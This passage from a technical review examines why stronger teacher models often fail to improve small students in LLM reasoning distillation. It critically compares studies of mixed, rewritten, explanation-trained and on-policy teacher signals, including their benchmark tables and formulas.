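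But training on the mixed data used larger batches, and therefore a tenth as many parameter updates. The larger batches were probably meant to include both kinds of trace in every update. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7B student with the same batch size on both datasets, Mix-Large had no advantage over the large teacher's traces alone.

This removes most of the support for Mix-Large, but the 7B student was a poor candidate for mixing. It had already done better with the large teacher than with the small one, so it had no gap for a mixture to close. Kajitsuka and colleagues did not repeat the test with a 3B student or with Mix-Long.

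*MiCoTA* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reran Mix-Long with slightly different teachers and included the missing baselines. The 7B student scored 45.9 before training and 45.8 after. The 3B student rose from 39.4 to 41.7, but two AIME questions account for more than half of the gain, and its MATH-500 score fell from 62.8% to 60.2%. The best evidence for mixing comes from the 1.5B student, which gained 5.6 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GSM8K.

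### Shorter traces from a mid-sized teacher

Ding and colleagues' own method, MiCoTA, replaces the mixture with traces of medium length. A 32B reasoning model first writes long traces for 12,000 problems from MATH. A 14B instruction-tuned model learns the long style by training on these traces. Ding and colleagues then merge the 14B model's parameters from before and after this training. Merging discards a random share of the changes from training, scales up the rest and combines them with the original values. The merged model reasons in the long style but writes about half as much, and the student trains on its traces.

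| Student | Before training | 32B teacher, long traces | 14B teacher, long traces | Merged 14B teacher, medium traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 40.5 | 44.9 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.4 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.3 | 21.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 |

All three students of the unmerged 14B model still scored below their baselines, so a smaller teacher was not enough by itself. For the 3B student, changing the teacher added 1.2 points and merging added another 10.2. Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement to the traces' medium length. But merging also moves the teacher back toward an ordinary Qwen instruction model, and the students are Qwen instruction models too. The traces may have become easier to learn from because they were shorter, more familiar to the students, or both. Cutting the unmerged teacher's traces to the same length without changing their style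 could separate the two explanations.

On MATH-500, the 3B student scored 61.6% with medium traces and 46.2% with the 32B teacher's long ones, a gap far too large to be noise. Medium traces' advantage over no training is much less certain. Six questions, one from AIME and five from AMC, account for 3.2 points of the 7B student's 3.5-point gain, and its MATH-500 score fell from 72.6% to 70.4%. The problems came from the same pool in each comparison, but medium traces contain less text, so the amount of training was not equal.

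Ding and colleagues also measured how predictable each training set was by dividing the untrained student's total surprisal by the number of characters. For all three students, the lower a set's surprisal, the higher the final score, across the four sets compared (the three in the table and Mix-Long). Average surprisal had been a poor guide to choosing a teacher when most of the traces were long, but these sets differ greatly in length and style, so a crude measure may be enough to tell them apart.

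### Replacing improbable tokens

A more precise method, reverse speculative decoding, intervenes at each token. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and a large one checks them, to generate the large model's text faster. *Speculative Knowledge Distillation* (2024) adapted this to training by keeping the student's proposed token if it was among the teacher's most probable candidates. *In Their Own Words* (Kim, Seo and Lee, 2025) introduced the reverse procedure, in which the teacher proposes each token and the student's probabilities determine whether it is accepted.

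At each position, the procedure draws a token from the teacher. If the student gives it a probability of at least 1%, the token joins the trace. If not, the procedure draws a token from the student's own distribution and uses that. The threshold corresponds to a surprisal of 4.6. Here is how part of a trace for Roger's tennis balls might come about, with invented probabilities:

| Teacher's proposal | Student's probability | Token added |
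|---|---|---|
| "Two" | 0.06 | "Two" |
| "cans" | 0.70 | "cans" |
| "yield" | 0.004 | "make", drawn from the student |
| "6" | 0.92 | "6" |

The teacher continues from the altered text, so its next proposal follows "make" and not "yield". Here the replacement only changes the wording. If the improbable token had been a step the student didn't know, the student's substitute could well have been wrong, leaving the teacher to continue from a mistake. Kim and colleagues therefore generated up to 16 traces per problem and kept a correct one.

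Kim and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B as the student and a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces as the teacher. The teacher solved 234 of the 1,000 problems in the s1 set by itself, and the joint procedure solved 180 of those. The procedure replaced 0.64% of tokens, or about 27 in a typical trace of 4,266. For the problems it failed to solve, they kept the first 128 tokens of a failed attempt. The scores in the next table are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

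| Training traces | Share of tokens with probability below 1% | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1's | 6.70% | 20.6 |
| The 7B teacher's | 2.98% | 20.3 |
| The student's own | 0.00% | 25.8 |
| Student proposes, teacher checks | 0.72% | 20.9 |
| Teacher proposes, student checks (1%) | 0.09% | 27.2 |
| Teacher proposes, student checks (0.3%) | 2.02% | 24.5 |

Reverse speculative decoding was the only approach in the table that beat the baseline, and only by 1.3 points. Guessing alone scores about 25% on GPQA, and the student scored 24.8% before training and 26.8% after. With DeepSeek-R1's traces it scored 12.9%, well below chance, which suggests that it often gave no answer. GPQA accounts for 3.0 of the 5.3 points lost with R1's traces. It also explains the poor result for the method in which the student proposes, because that student scored 4.2% on GPQA and about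 the same as the baseline on the other three tests. The fall on MATH-500 from 65.4% to 58.2% is better evidence that R1's traces harmed the student.

Kim and colleagues consider the share of very improbable tokens the best predictor of failure. A low share isn't enough for success, since the student's own traces contained no such tokens and taught it nothing. *Hint Tuning* (2026) also reports that a model learned more from its own traces than from DeepSeek-R1's. That result may be modest, because the table shows that a student's own traces can do better than another model's just by leaving the student unchanged while the other model's make it worse.

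The two students trained on very different amounts of text. DeepSeek-R1's student had 1,000 complete traces, while the student in the new method had 180, plus 820 short openings. Less text gives a student less opportunity to drift from a good starting point, as it did with larger batches. A fairer comparison is with the student's own traces. When Kim and colleagues gave the student enough extra attempts to match the new method's computation, it solved 189 problems, and training on those solutions left its score at 25.9. The teacher therefore seems to have added about a point.

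### Whether the rewritten traces help other students

Kim and colleagues gave the traces made for Qwen3-0.6B to six other models, and five of them fell below their baselines, by between 0.8 points (Llama-3.2-1B) and 7.6 points (Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning). The sixth, Phi-4-Mini, gained 2.8 points, more than twice as much as Qwen3-0.6B did. It is a clear exception to their conclusion that the traces consistently fail to transfer.

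Qwen3-1.7B provides the best evidence that the match matters. It lost 4.5 points with the borrowed traces but gained 2.5 with traces the same teacher made for it. Llama-3.2-1B gained only 0.1 points with custom traces. Its own style is terse, and the traces made for it averaged 1,081 tokens, so they may have had little room for extended reasoning.

A student changes as it learns, so in theory a teacher should keep adjusting its lessons. Kim and colleagues tried this for three rounds, making new traces for the updated student after every five passes. The final score was 23.7, below the baseline and 3.5 points lower than after a single round of 15 passes. They suggest that each round narrows the student's range, since the new traces can contain only what is probable under the current student. The procedure doesn't check whether those traces improve the student's reasoning.

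### A teacher trained to explain

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for solving problems. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, rewarded a model for explaining them. Their 7B teacher sees the question and the full solution and has to write the reasoning that connects the two. A second 7B model acts as the student. It reads the question and explanation, and the reward depends on its probabilities. Leaving out a refinement for extreme values, the reward is

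$$R=\operatorname{avg}_t\,\log p_S(s_t\mid q,e,s_{<t})\;-\;\lambda\,\operatorname{avg}_t\,D_t$$

where *q* is the question, *e* the explanation, $s_t$ a token of the solution and λ a weight. The log probability is high if the explanation makes the solution unsurprising to the student. $D_t$ is a penalty on token *t* of the explanation, and it measures how far the student's probabilities for that token differ from the teacher's. It uses the KL divergence,

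$$D=\sum_v p_T(v)\,\ln\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when the teacher favors tokens the student considers unlikely. The teacher's probabilities take the solution into account and the student's do not.

The penalty is meant to stop the teacher from giving the answer away. Suppose the whole explanation of Roger's problem is "11". The solution is then easy to predict, so its log probability is high. But the teacher, which has seen the solution, might give "11" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, while the student, which has not, gives it 0.01. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the penalty is 3.8. An explanation that starts from Roger's 5 balls and adds the 6 new ones reaches the same answer through steps the student could have expected.

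One large leap in a long explanation may barely change the average penalty. If one token has a penalty of 4 and the other 399 have none, the average is 0.01. For this reason, Cetin and colleagues also count the largest penalty and the probability of the solution's least probable token.

### How the reward compares with optimal teaching

The optimal-teaching objective scores a set of demonstrations by the student's errors after training on it, plus a penalty. Cetin and colleagues' reward scores one explanation using a fixed student that reads it but does not train on it. It also tests that student on the problem just explained, although teaching is meant to help with new problems. These shortcuts avoid having to train a student on every candidate set. The reward also has no explicit penalty for length, and Cetin and colleagues found that badly balanced versions of it led to repetitive and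 overly long explanations.

The reward can also favor lessons that teach little. If the student already solves a problem, almost any sensible explanation makes the solution probable, so the penalty determines which one scores highest. That explanation will be close to what the student would have written anyway, a weakness common to methods based on likelihood.

Cetin and colleagues tested this shortcut. Before any reinforcement learning, their teacher generated 16 explanations for each problem. They ranked these by reward, put the top-ranked explanations in one training set, the second-ranked in another and so on, and trained a 7B student on each set. The correlation between rank and the students' performance was above 0.89. This supports using the reward to judge which explanations help, at least for a student like the one that supplied the probabilities.

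The next table compares the trained teacher's explanations with Bespoke-Stratos, the public set of DeepSeek-R1 traces, on the same questions. Scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

| Student | Demonstrations | Before training | DeepSeek-R1's traces | 7B teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
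| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

Every student improved on its baseline, and the number of examples and the training settings were the same for both teachers. Cetin and colleagues say their teacher outperforms one about a hundred times its size. With 17,000 demonstrations, though, the 32B student's lead amounts to six questions across the three tests, and the 7B student's to fourteen. A safer claim is that the small teacher did about as well, which is still remarkable. Sakana AI, the Japanese company where they work, says training the 32B student took less than a day on a single compute node. The small teacher had some help from DeepSeek-R1, because it was briefly fine-tuned on Bespoke-Stratos before its reinforcement learning began.

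Comparing two teachers of the same size gives better evidence of the value of learning to explain. Cetin and colleagues also trained the 7B model in the usual way, with a reward for correct answers, and used its traces to prepare a student for further reinforcement learning. That student ended with an average of 38.6, slightly below where it had started, or 43.9 when GPT-4.1 mini cleaned up the traces first. A student prepared with the explaining teacher's text ended with 50.5. The explaining teacher had a different reward, but it was also given the solution, which may account for some of the gap.

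*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* found that giving the teacher the answer seriously harmed distillation, and the traces tended to reveal the answer early. The penalty $D_t$ discourages early disclosure, which may be why the two results differ.

### Removing failed steps

One can also edit existing long traces instead of writing new explanations. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories*, focus on failed steps, which belong to an approach the teacher later abandons. To sum the odd divisors of 60, for example, a teacher might add up all twelve divisors to get 168, try halving the total, see that this doesn't work and start again from the divisors of 15. The steps that compute and halve 168 are failed steps. Although the teacher recovers, the student's loss still rewards it for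 predicting them.

Luo and colleagues tested whether failed steps matter by training three students on 10,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces with failed steps and on 10,000 without them. The students generally did better and gave shorter answers when trained on the traces without failed steps. Teachers abandon more attempts on harder problems, so the two sets may also have differed in difficulty.

Their method, CARD, trains a model of 7B or 8B parameters to rewrite traces. Its reward has two parts:

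- The distribution alignment reward is higher when the student, without seeing the original trace, can predict the rewritten one. It is also higher when the student's probabilities for the answer are about the same after reading either version.
- The logical coherence reward is 1 if a language model acting as judge finds no failed steps in the rewritten trace, and 0 if it finds any.

The two are multiplied, so a rewritten trace with even one failed step scores zero, however predictable it is. A rewrite that mentions the editing also scores zero. The trained model then rewrites only the 8,819 of 30,000 traces that contain failed steps, and the student trains on the rewritten and unchanged traces together.

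| Student | Mathematics: before | Raw traces | CARD | Other subjects: before | Raw traces | CARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 51.8 | 54.2 | 70.0 | 56.3 | 71.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 31.5 | 33.9 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.4 | 11.4 | 13.8 | 28.5 | 27.5 | 31.0 |

The mathematics figures average six tests, and the other figures average the school science questions of ARC-Challenge and the non-mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, an exam in many subjects. The comparison is well controlled. It includes the baseline, and both students trained on 30,000 examples from the same traces. Three repeated runs with Qwen2.5-7B gave an average gain in mathematics of 2.6 points over raw traces, with a standard deviation of 0.2.

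Luo and colleagues emphasize that Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.7 points higher outside mathematics when trained with CARD than with raw traces. Nearly all of that difference comes from the harm done by raw traces, which lowered the student's score by 13.6 points from its baseline. CARD raised it by only 1.1. The largest drop with raw traces was on ARC-Challenge, from 87.4% to 67.1%. Training on mathematics is unlikely to have erased that much knowledge of school science, so the student may have changed how it answers such questions.

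### What protected the student's other abilities

Failed steps can't fully explain that damage. When Luo and colleagues dropped all the traces with failed steps, Qwen2.5-7B still scored only 56.4 outside mathematics, and when they replaced those traces with DeepSeek-R1 traces that had no failed steps, it scored 57.6. But when they used solutions from the rewriting model before its training as the replacements, the score was 70.5, almost as high as with CARD. That model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as the student, so training the student on some of its own solutions was apparently enough to preserve its general abilities, without either reward.

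Luo and colleagues rewrote randomly chosen shares of the data, from a quarter to all of it, and the best score outside mathematics was 52.7, lower than with raw traces. This is a problem for the explanation that text in the student's style protects the student, because rewriting more traces should then protect it more. Rewriting traces that had no failed steps seems to have done harm, for reasons that remain unclear.

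The evidence for the rewards is stronger in mathematics. CARD beat the mixture with untrained solutions by 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 8.5 for Llama-3.2-3B. Removing any single component of the reward lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 1.6 to 2.2 points, which is most of CARD's advantage over raw traces for that model. Scores varied by about 0.7 points between runs, so the components' effects are too similar to rank.

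The benefit of CARD's rewritten traces depends less on the exact student than the benefit of Kim and colleagues' traces does. Llama-3.2-3B gained 2.5 points over raw traces when the rewriting model was trained with Llama-3.2-3B's own probabilities, 1.6 points with Qwen2.5-7B's, and 0.8 points with Llama-3.2-1B's. So some of the benefit comes from matching the rewriting model to the student, but the traces would also help any of these students without that match. Similarly, a 32B model learned from Cetin and colleagues' explanations, even though their reward used a 7B model's probabilities.

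### Whether language models adapt to a learner by themselves

These methods would be unnecessary if a strong model already adapted its demonstrations to its student. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, tested whether language models work out what a learner is missing or rely on simpler rules. They used a game from earlier research on human teachers, in which a learner moves down through a network of points and collects the reward at each. The learner knows only some of the links and takes the best route it knows. The teacher sees the whole network and the learner's route, and may reveal one link.

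In an invented example, the start S leads to A (2 points) and B (5 points). A leads to C (3), and B leads to C and D (8). The learner goes from S to A to C and collects 5 points, although going through B to D would give it 13. The learner is more likely to be missing the link from S to B than the one from B to D, because it would probably have gone to B if it had known how. A teacher that looks only for high rewards would reveal the link from B to D instead.

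The optimal teacher calculates this with Bayes' theorem. It doesn't know whether the learner knows each of three links, so there are eight possible states of knowledge, five of which are consistent with the learner's route. In four of those five, the learner doesn't know the link from S to B. If all five are equally likely, revealing that link raises the learner's score by 3.8 points on average, compared with 1.6 for revealing the link from B to D.

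Most of the language models chose links much as this optimal teacher would and scored nearly as well. Human teachers fell into two groups, those who reasoned about the learner and those who followed the rewards. A few models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also more mixed.

Harootonian and colleagues then asked the models, during practice, to mark three links the learner probably didn't know before choosing one to reveal. This exercise had improved people's teaching, even after it ended. The language models marked sensible links, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve and in some cases got worse. So a developer who asks a teacher to list a student's weaknesses before writing a trace can't assume the trace will address them.

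These models had some prompting to adapt, because they received a description of the learner, its route and a request to help with its score. A teacher in ordinary distillation sees only the question. The game's learner also absorbs a new link at once and then plans perfectly, so it resembles the idealized learners of the theory more than a network under fine-tuning. The results suggest that strong models can infer what a simple learner lacks if they see its behavior. The game can't show whether they can do the same for a 3B model's mathematics and write a trace that repairs the gap.

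## Teachers that respond to the student's own attempts

Strong teachers may fail because their demonstrations contain text the student would never write. Interactive teaching can test this explanation by having the student write the text and the teacher only score it. If the explanation is right, stronger teachers should then produce better students, but in several experiments they did not.

### How on-policy distillation works

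In on-policy distillation, training repeats four steps:

1. The student samples an attempt at a question.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given to each token, but writes nothing itself.
3. The training program compares the two models' probabilities for each token.
4. An update makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise. The updated student then writes the next attempts.

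The signal for the token at position *t* is

$$a_t=\log p_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where *y* is now the student's text. Suppose the student writes that Roger's two cans of 3 balls make "5", a token to which it gave a probability of 0.3. If the teacher gives it 0.01, the signal is ln(0.01/0.3), or −3.4. If the student had written "6", with probabilities of 0.6 from the student and 0.95 from the teacher, the signal would be +0.46. Nothing in this procedure checks the final answer.

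Averaged over the tokens the student might write, the signal is the negative of the reverse KL divergence,

$$\sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

which weights each token by the student's probability. The forward KL divergence weights it by the teacher's.

On-policy distillation trains the student on the situations its own mistakes create, which fixed demonstrations don't do. The teacher's feedback also changes with the student, as in iterative machine teaching, but this teacher doesn't choose the problems or calculate which update would help most. The main drawback is that the student gets no feedback on tokens it never writes.

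### The same teacher with either model's text

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) reports the most direct test, which keeps the teacher fixed and changes only whether the student or the teacher writes the text. The test used 1B Llama students and 8B teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The direction of the KL divergence mattered more. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% in every setting, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

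Unfamiliar text therefore did little harm in itself, but the teachers' responses averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, and the study did not compare stronger and weaker teachers. Student-written text did help when the students moved on to a harder version of the CountDown puzzle, raising their accuracy by 10% to 15%.

Piskorz and colleagues also told a teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained on their own text with reverse KL, the usual combination in on-policy distillation, mostly kept answering in English. Students trained with the other combinations switched almost completely to Spanish. The usual method seems to filter out much of a teacher's style, so if a strong teacher fails with it, the cause is probably something other than its style.

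### A 1.7B teacher against a 4B teacher

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, taught the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two Qwen3 teachers that had received extra reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over seven mathematics tests. The student scored 4.5 before training and 22.4 after reinforcement learning without a teacher.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student, plain signal | Student, clipped signal | Student, compressed signal |
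|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.2 | 28.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| 4B | 65.4 | 26.7 | 28.1 | 26.8 |

Clipping cuts off extreme values of the signal. Compression shrinks them logarithmically, so −3.4 becomes −1.5.

The 4B teacher is 15 points better at mathematics, but its students did slightly worse in all three versions. Wang and colleagues call this a striking failure and describe a student that stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. In their final results, however, that student scores 9.4%, or 13.5% with clipping, so the small differences in the table are more reliable than that description. Students also did clearly better with either teacher than with none.

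When the student was the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B instead of the base model, the order mostly reversed. The 4B teacher led on three of four competition tests and averaged 34.4 against 33.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that this student was better matched to the 4B teacher, but a one-point difference is weak evidence.

### Whether the scores favor correct attempts

To explain their results, Wang and colleagues measure whether a teacher's scores separate correct attempts from wrong ones. If $\bar a(y)$ is the average signal over all the tokens of an attempt, the teacher's informativeness is

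$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar a(y)\mid y\text{ is correct}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\bar a(y)\mid y\text{ is wrong}\big]$$

For example, if correct attempts average −0.05 and wrong ones −0.12, the informativeness is 0.07. Negative informativeness means the feedback discourages correct attempts more than wrong ones.

Informativeness stayed negative for the 4B teacher, while for the 1.7B teacher it started negative and rose above zero. It stayed near zero for two Qwen3 teachers without the extra reinforcement learning, and their students improved quickly and then leveled off. These results fit the explanation, but four teachers is a very small sample. The best and worst teachers also both started below zero, so a developer could not have used the measure's initial sign to choose between them.

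Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a case that informativeness can't explain. Their student, DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model, improved when taught by JustRL-1.5B, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning. It did not improve when taught by DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, which is slightly better at mathematics. When one correct and one wrong attempt were picked at random, JustRL-1.5B scored the correct one higher 73% of the time, and the 7B model 75% of the time. Scoring correct attempts higher is therefore not enough to make a model a successful teacher.

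### Tokens the student never writes

A mismatch between the models remains even when the student writes the text, because the teacher must evaluate text it would not write itself. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two teacher-student pairs that differed in how many of their most probable next tokens the two models shared. In the closer pair, DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model and JustRL-1.5B, the student's average over nine mathematics tests rose from 37.1% to 45.7%. In the more distant pair, Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the student's average stayed at 6.9%.

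The distant pair's student often fell into loops, in one case writing "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The teacher did not correct this, because after enough repetitions another one is the most probable continuation, so the two models' predictions agreed almost perfectly. When Yu and colleagues gave the teacher the beginning of such a loop, it continued the loop 93% of the time. After training, 65.5% of the student's responses contained no final answer in the required format.

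The student also missed useful corrections because it rarely generated some of the tokens the teacher preferred. At the positions where it most underrated these tokens, it gave them a median probability of about 0.0002, or about one in 5,000 tries. A demonstration would contain the token, so fine-tuning on it would strongly increase the token's probability.

Yu and colleagues changed the loss in three ways. They ignored positions where the models already agreed, limited how negative the signal could get, and trained the student directly on the teacher's 16 most probable tokens where it had given them too little probability. With the same teacher, the distant student reached 20.3%. The third change alone brought it to 18.3%. Some of the gain came from the student completing more of its answers, as the share without a final answer fell to 5.4%. For the closer pair, the new loss added only one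 point.

The two pairs differ in many ways besides mismatch, so comparing them proves little. The change of loss is better evidence because the teacher and student stayed the same. It shows that the student could learn more from this teacher than it did from the standard signal.

If a student rarely writes a useful step, problems it always fails should be especially bad training material. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restricted training to problems the student failed, and accuracy fell in all eight configurations. The same procedure raised accuracy by 4.6 points when training was not concentrated on failures.

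Long attempts are also a problem, because the teacher becomes less able to correct them as they go on. Li, Zuo and colleagues had the teacher take over partly finished student attempts. The teacher's accuracy was 37 points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. A teacher that can hardly improve an attempt by taking over is unlikely to give good feedback on the remaining tokens. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) reports better results from stopping the feedback once the teacher no longer clearly distinguishes between the student's likely next tokens.

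### Too different, or nothing new

In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) compared teachers for a programming student and a mathematics student. In each case, one teacher was a copy of the student that had already improved through reinforcement learning. The "gap" in the table is the average signal on the reasoning tokens the student wrote before training. A gap closer to zero means the teacher penalizes the student's choices less.

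| Task | Teacher | Teacher's score | Gap | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Descendant (9B) | 14.7 | −0.021 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Programming | Qwen3.8-27B | 30.4 | −0.121 | 7.1 | 3.7 |
| Programming | Qwen3.8-Flash (125B) | 35.0 | −0.123 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Mathematics | Descendant (1.5B) | 57.0 | −0.022 | 47.4 | 55.2 |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 77.4 | −0.067 | 47.4 | 48.2 |

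The programming results are the clearest evidence that a strong teacher can harm a student even when the student writes all the text. With the two stronger teachers, the student's typical reasoning shrank from about 57,000 tokens to fewer than 4,000. Shorter reasoning can't be the whole cause, because the student still got worse in a variant that kept its reasoning long.

Ma predicted before training that the descendant would be the better mathematics teacher, although only three of the eight registered predictions about that experiment came true. The evidence for closeness also has a large confound. Both successful teachers were descendants, and the mathematics one had already practiced on the training problems. When Ma tested a programming student that had first trained on Flash's demonstrations, the original descendant was again the closest teacher, but it did not help the student.

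Closeness alone can't be enough, because an exact copy of the student would be the closest possible teacher and would have nothing to teach. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that some stronger teachers come near this extreme. Their student was JustRL-1.5B, and their teachers were two of DeepSeek's distilled models: the 1.5B model from which JustRL-1.5B had been made, and the slightly stronger 7B model. Training with either teacher returned the student to about its level before reinforcement learning. As a teacher for this student, the 7B model was almost indistinguishable from the 1.5B model.

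Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, tested whether teachers succeed because they can solve more of the training problems. They taught DeepSeek's 1.5B model on 7,000 problems that both teachers, JustRL-1.5B and the 7B model, had solved, and on 7,000 that both had failed. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher, the student gained 4.4 points on the solved problems and 6.1 on the failed ones. With the 7B model, it gained nothing on either set. Correct answers from the teacher were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the student to improve.

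Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest that the student learns where to consider several options and where to commit to one. At each token, they measure how widely each model spreads its probabilities, then calculate how closely the two models' uncertainty rises and falls together over an attempt. Across ten teacher-student pairs, the lower this correlation was before training, the more the student gained. Ten pairs with only two students can't establish a general rule, but an experiment supports the idea. They built an artificial teacher that ranked tokens exactly as the student did but had JustRL-1.5B's uncertainty at each position. It raised the student's score by 2.2 points, compared with 4.8 for JustRL-1.5B itself.

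These results seem to conflict with Ma's, in which the most similar teachers taught the least. But the studies measure different kinds of similarity, and a good teacher may accept most of the student's text but differ at the places that matter. Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce such a teacher from a copy of the student. Ma's 32B mathematics teacher may have failed because it had nothing new to teach, since DeepSeek had trained it and the student on the same kind of data. That can't explain why the two large programming teachers did harm.

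### Strong teachers in pretraining

A different kind of experiment involves no reasoning traces and no student attempts. During pretraining on ordinary text, a teacher can supply its full probabilities for every next token. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a 1.7B student from scratch on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. The loss was

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

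where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss on the actual next token, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$ is the forward KL divergence from the teacher, and α is the teacher's weight. They chose the best of six weights for each teacher.

Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B model improved the student's accuracy on 15 tests by an average of 4.3%, the 3.8B model by 3.5% and the 8B model by 2.8%. More training could also make a large teacher less useful. The 8B teacher improved accuracy by 4.3% when it had trained on only 30 billion tokens and was a weaker model. These gains are relative to the student's accuracy of about 40% without a teacher, so the best and worst of these teachers differ by well under one percentage point.

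Every teacher in this study gave its probabilities for text from the same source, so unfamiliar writing can't explain the decline. Apparently, a stronger model's probabilities can be less useful to a small student even on ordinary text. The effect is much milder than the damage to Ma's programming student and may have a different cause.

### What is left of the mismatch explanation

Unfamiliar text can't be the only reason strong teachers fail, since some still fail when the student writes all the text. It may still matter for long traces, which Piskorz and colleagues hardly tested. The broader problem may be that the teacher's preferences are too far from the student's for token-by-token feedback to be useful. The best evidence for this is that Yu and colleagues got a failing teacher-student pair to work by changing only the loss. Their result also weakens the idea that such a student is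 simply too small to learn from a strong teacher.

When the teacher and student are too different, training the student on the teacher's text first may bring them closer. In one of Li, Zuo and colleagues' experiments, a student that first trained on 200,000 of the teacher's responses did better in on-policy distillation than one that started directly, though the first student also had much more training. Bringing the models closer would not help when the teacher has nothing new to teach because it already resembles an earlier version of the student, so that failure needs a different remedy.

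Neither remedy stops the standard signal from rewarding agreement with the teacher, even when the student has found a valid solution of its own. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proposes weighting each of the teacher's choices by whether it makes the student more likely to succeed when continuing alone from there. This comes closer to the aim of machine teaching, because the weights depend on what this particular student can do with the teacher's advice.
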